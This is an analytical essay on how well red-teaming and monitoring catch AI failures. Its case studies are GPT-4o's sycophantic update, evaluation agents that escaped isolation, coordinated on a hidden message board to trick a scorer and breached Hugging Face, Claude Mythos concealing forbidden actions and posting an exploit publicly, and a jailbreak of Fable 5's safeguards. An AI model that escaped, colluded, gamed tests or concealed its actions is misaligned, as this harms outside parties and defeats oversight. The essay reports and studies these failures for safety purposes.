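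He may be right, but we can't tell from one case how much weight to give such impressions. Suppose testers feel uneasy about every bad update and half of the good ones. If two of 20 updates are bad, they will feel uneasy about those two and nine good ones. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers were uneasy about updates that turned out well, so nobody can say how many good releases a stricter rule would have blocked.

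After the launch, OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's background instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad advice could have affected many people.

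OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early. The last two changes could also help with harms that OpenAI hasn't yet learned to measure.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI safety test led to a break-in at another company. The test measured how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran the AI agents in isolated environments to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out, exchanged messages on an improvised board and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for ways to pass the test.

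OpenAI's summary and its longer technical report give this timeline:

- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop it.
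- **4–7 July:** The agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI closed the security holes it had found, which also cleared the message board, and resumed the tests.
- **8 July:** Agents rebuilt the board and got back onto the internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- **19–21 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

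The worrying behaviour had already appeared several times, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. In June, METR had taken some comfort from the idea that OpenAI would notice anything worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour. Some of OpenAI's staff did notice something worse, but the company didn't respond in time.

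Another problem was that the evaluation measured whether agents could complete hacking tasks, while the danger came from what they did when they couldn't. An agent that gives up and an agent that attacks another company can both be scored as failing the same task. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

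OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company had monitored much of its other work this way, but not these evaluations. OpenAI's claim is plausible, but it is judging the system on an attack it has already studied in detail, and a different attack might be harder to recognise.

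Researchers from METR and Redwood Research also investigated, spending a total of six days at OpenAI (METR, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in the agents' reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

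Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own investigation. The evidence about the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI had little reason to invent evidence of its own mistakes, but readers can't tell whether there were other warnings.

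In later tests, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This suggests that the evaluation greatly overstated the risk from the same models in ordinary use. But the main model in the breach was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule requiring tests before public release wouldn't have covered it.

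### Hacking skills that testing found

Of the cases in this section, Claude Mythos Preview most strongly supports testing before release. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most worried by the model's ability, in Anthropic's internal tests, to turn security flaws into usable parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete one.

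Anthropic gave Mythos only to a selected group of technology and cybersecurity companies. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. The results led Anthropic to hold back the model, which had not happened in any of the six earlier exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed.

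The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview separately and found it better at hacking than earlier models. The separate testing is useful because announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell can also be good publicity. Two years before, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the institute told it to and gave it access. These were controlled evaluations, so they don't show that the model could do the same against well-defended companies.

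Anthropic doesn't seem to have aimed for these abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article, reports that the company didn't train the model on security tasks, and that the skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. The abilities therefore emerged as a by-product, but they weren't completely unexpected, since finding flaws in programs is closely related to writing programs, and the institute had been tracking rapid improvement in hacking since 2023. It was probably easier to predict that hacking ability would improve than to predict by how much.

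The case therefore shows that testing can find a dangerous ability a developer is already looking for, but it provides much less evidence about whether testing can find dangers that nobody has listed.

Some of the model's other behaviour was too rare for a small test to detect reliably. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. A larger test would help only if Anthropic could also recognise the behaviour.

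The card also describes an incident in which the model gained broad internet access from a system that was supposed to reach only a few services. It told the researcher, as instructed, but then posted details of the exploit on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic published this three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By July, an agent escaping from a restricted environment was a known kind of failure, though not necessarily on that scale or with so much cooperation between agents.

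### The dispute over Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but has safeguards to keep the public from using its hacking abilities. Anthropic concluded in its system card that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic complied by shutting both off for everyone.

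According to Anthropic, officials acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Amazon researchers had flagged the technique, according to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (Tom's Hardware). The standoff lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic added a single filter to block the technique.

It is debatable whether this counts as a failure of testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that its staff and outside groups, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks probably existed, as they do for every safeguard in the industry. The jailbreak in question had revealed a few minor, known flaws, and Anthropic found that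 other public models could detect the same flaws without a jailbreak.

Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem and the government's letter gave no details. But the testers and the government seem to have been asking different questions. A team could search for a universal jailbreak for another thousand hours, find none, and still not know how much harm a narrow one must do to justify a recall.

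Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it has started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The standard could give everyone a way to decide in advance which jailbreaks should delay a release, but it won't help testers find more of them.

The speed of the discovery isn't very surprising, given how many people suddenly had access. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million people can use a model and one in 10,000 spends an hour trying to break it, that adds up to 10,000 hours, which could easily exceed all the testing before release.

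### Why cases can't tell us how often testing fails

Failures are much more likely to become public than successes. Newspapers write about a chatbot that insults its users, but a jailbreak that a tester finds and the developer fixes before release may get only a line in a system card.

A simple formula shows how misleading the public record can be:

publicly known misses = D × (1 − c) × v

The number of publicly known failures isn't enough to judge how well models were tested, because it also depends on how many models have serious defects and what share of the missed defects becomes public. Suppose that 30 models each have one serious defect. If testers catch 90% of the defects and every missed defect becomes public, the public will hear about three failures. If testers catch only 10% and one in nine missed defects becomes public, the public will also hear about three.

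A list of famous failures doesn't show how often red-teaming fails. Even a short list isn't evidence that red-teaming usually works, because companies may never notice some failures or may keep them private. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face hadn't detected the intrusion, the public might have waited longer for the disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

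The failures that become public are also unrepresentative. A user who gets a strange message from Bing can post it online, and a company can find an intruder in its network. It is much harder to notice that a model gives slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients, because each answer may look reasonable by itself.

To estimate how often testing fails, researchers need to know how many releases there were and how many went wrong. OpenAI, for example, said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launch. If the sycophantic update was one of the five and none of the others had a comparable problem, the failure rate was 20%. But with only five updates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%, and it would be wrong to apply even that range to other companies or to dangerous abilities.

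METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. It had documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These records would be more useful if they also included problems that testers found and fixed, because companies could then compare what their tests caught with what appeared later. The airline industry similarly learns from near misses as well as crashes.

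### Monitoring after release

Developers can keep looking for failures after people start using a model. Microsoft defended this approach in May 2023, saying that what it learned from real use during the preview had been critical to Bing's success. One objection is that this makes the public part of the test, often without much choice. Starting with a small group puts fewer people at risk, but the objection still applies to them.

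Public use reveals failures that testing misses mainly because it involves far more messages. If a failure happens once in a million messages, and 500 million people each send one message a week, it will happen about 500 times a week. A test of 10,000 similar messages before release would have only about a 1% chance of producing it.

Monitoring can also reveal patterns that no single conversation contains, such as an attack spread over a month or several accounts. People may start using a model for something new. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that users had turned to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A test based on the previous year's conversations would have underrepresented that use.

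The failures are hard to find among millions of ordinary messages. If a monitor detects 90% of the 500 failures and wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, it will flag 450 failures and about 500,000 harmless messages, so only about one flag in 1,100 will mark a real failure. A company can reduce false alarms by looking for accounts with several flags, but it is then more likely to miss someone who succeeds on the first attempt.

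Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless, and the company can adjust how strictly they treat doubtful requests. Anthropic also requires that conversations be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, although it says this has caused problems with customers. Some presumably object because the conversations contain private or commercially sensitive material.

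Monitoring can miss some of the same problems as earlier tests. If OpenAI had watched only users' ratings after releasing the sycophantic update, it might have concluded that everything was fine. Monitoring also detects some harms too late. Although a developer can withdraw an update that flatters people, it can't take back instructions for a weapon once someone has them. Developers also usually can't see how people use models that anyone can download.

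Even a good alert is useful only if somebody responds. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has set its monitors to message researchers and security engineers automatically. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the responders correctly identified the source of the activity but let the evaluation continue. The new rule would have made a difference that day only if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.
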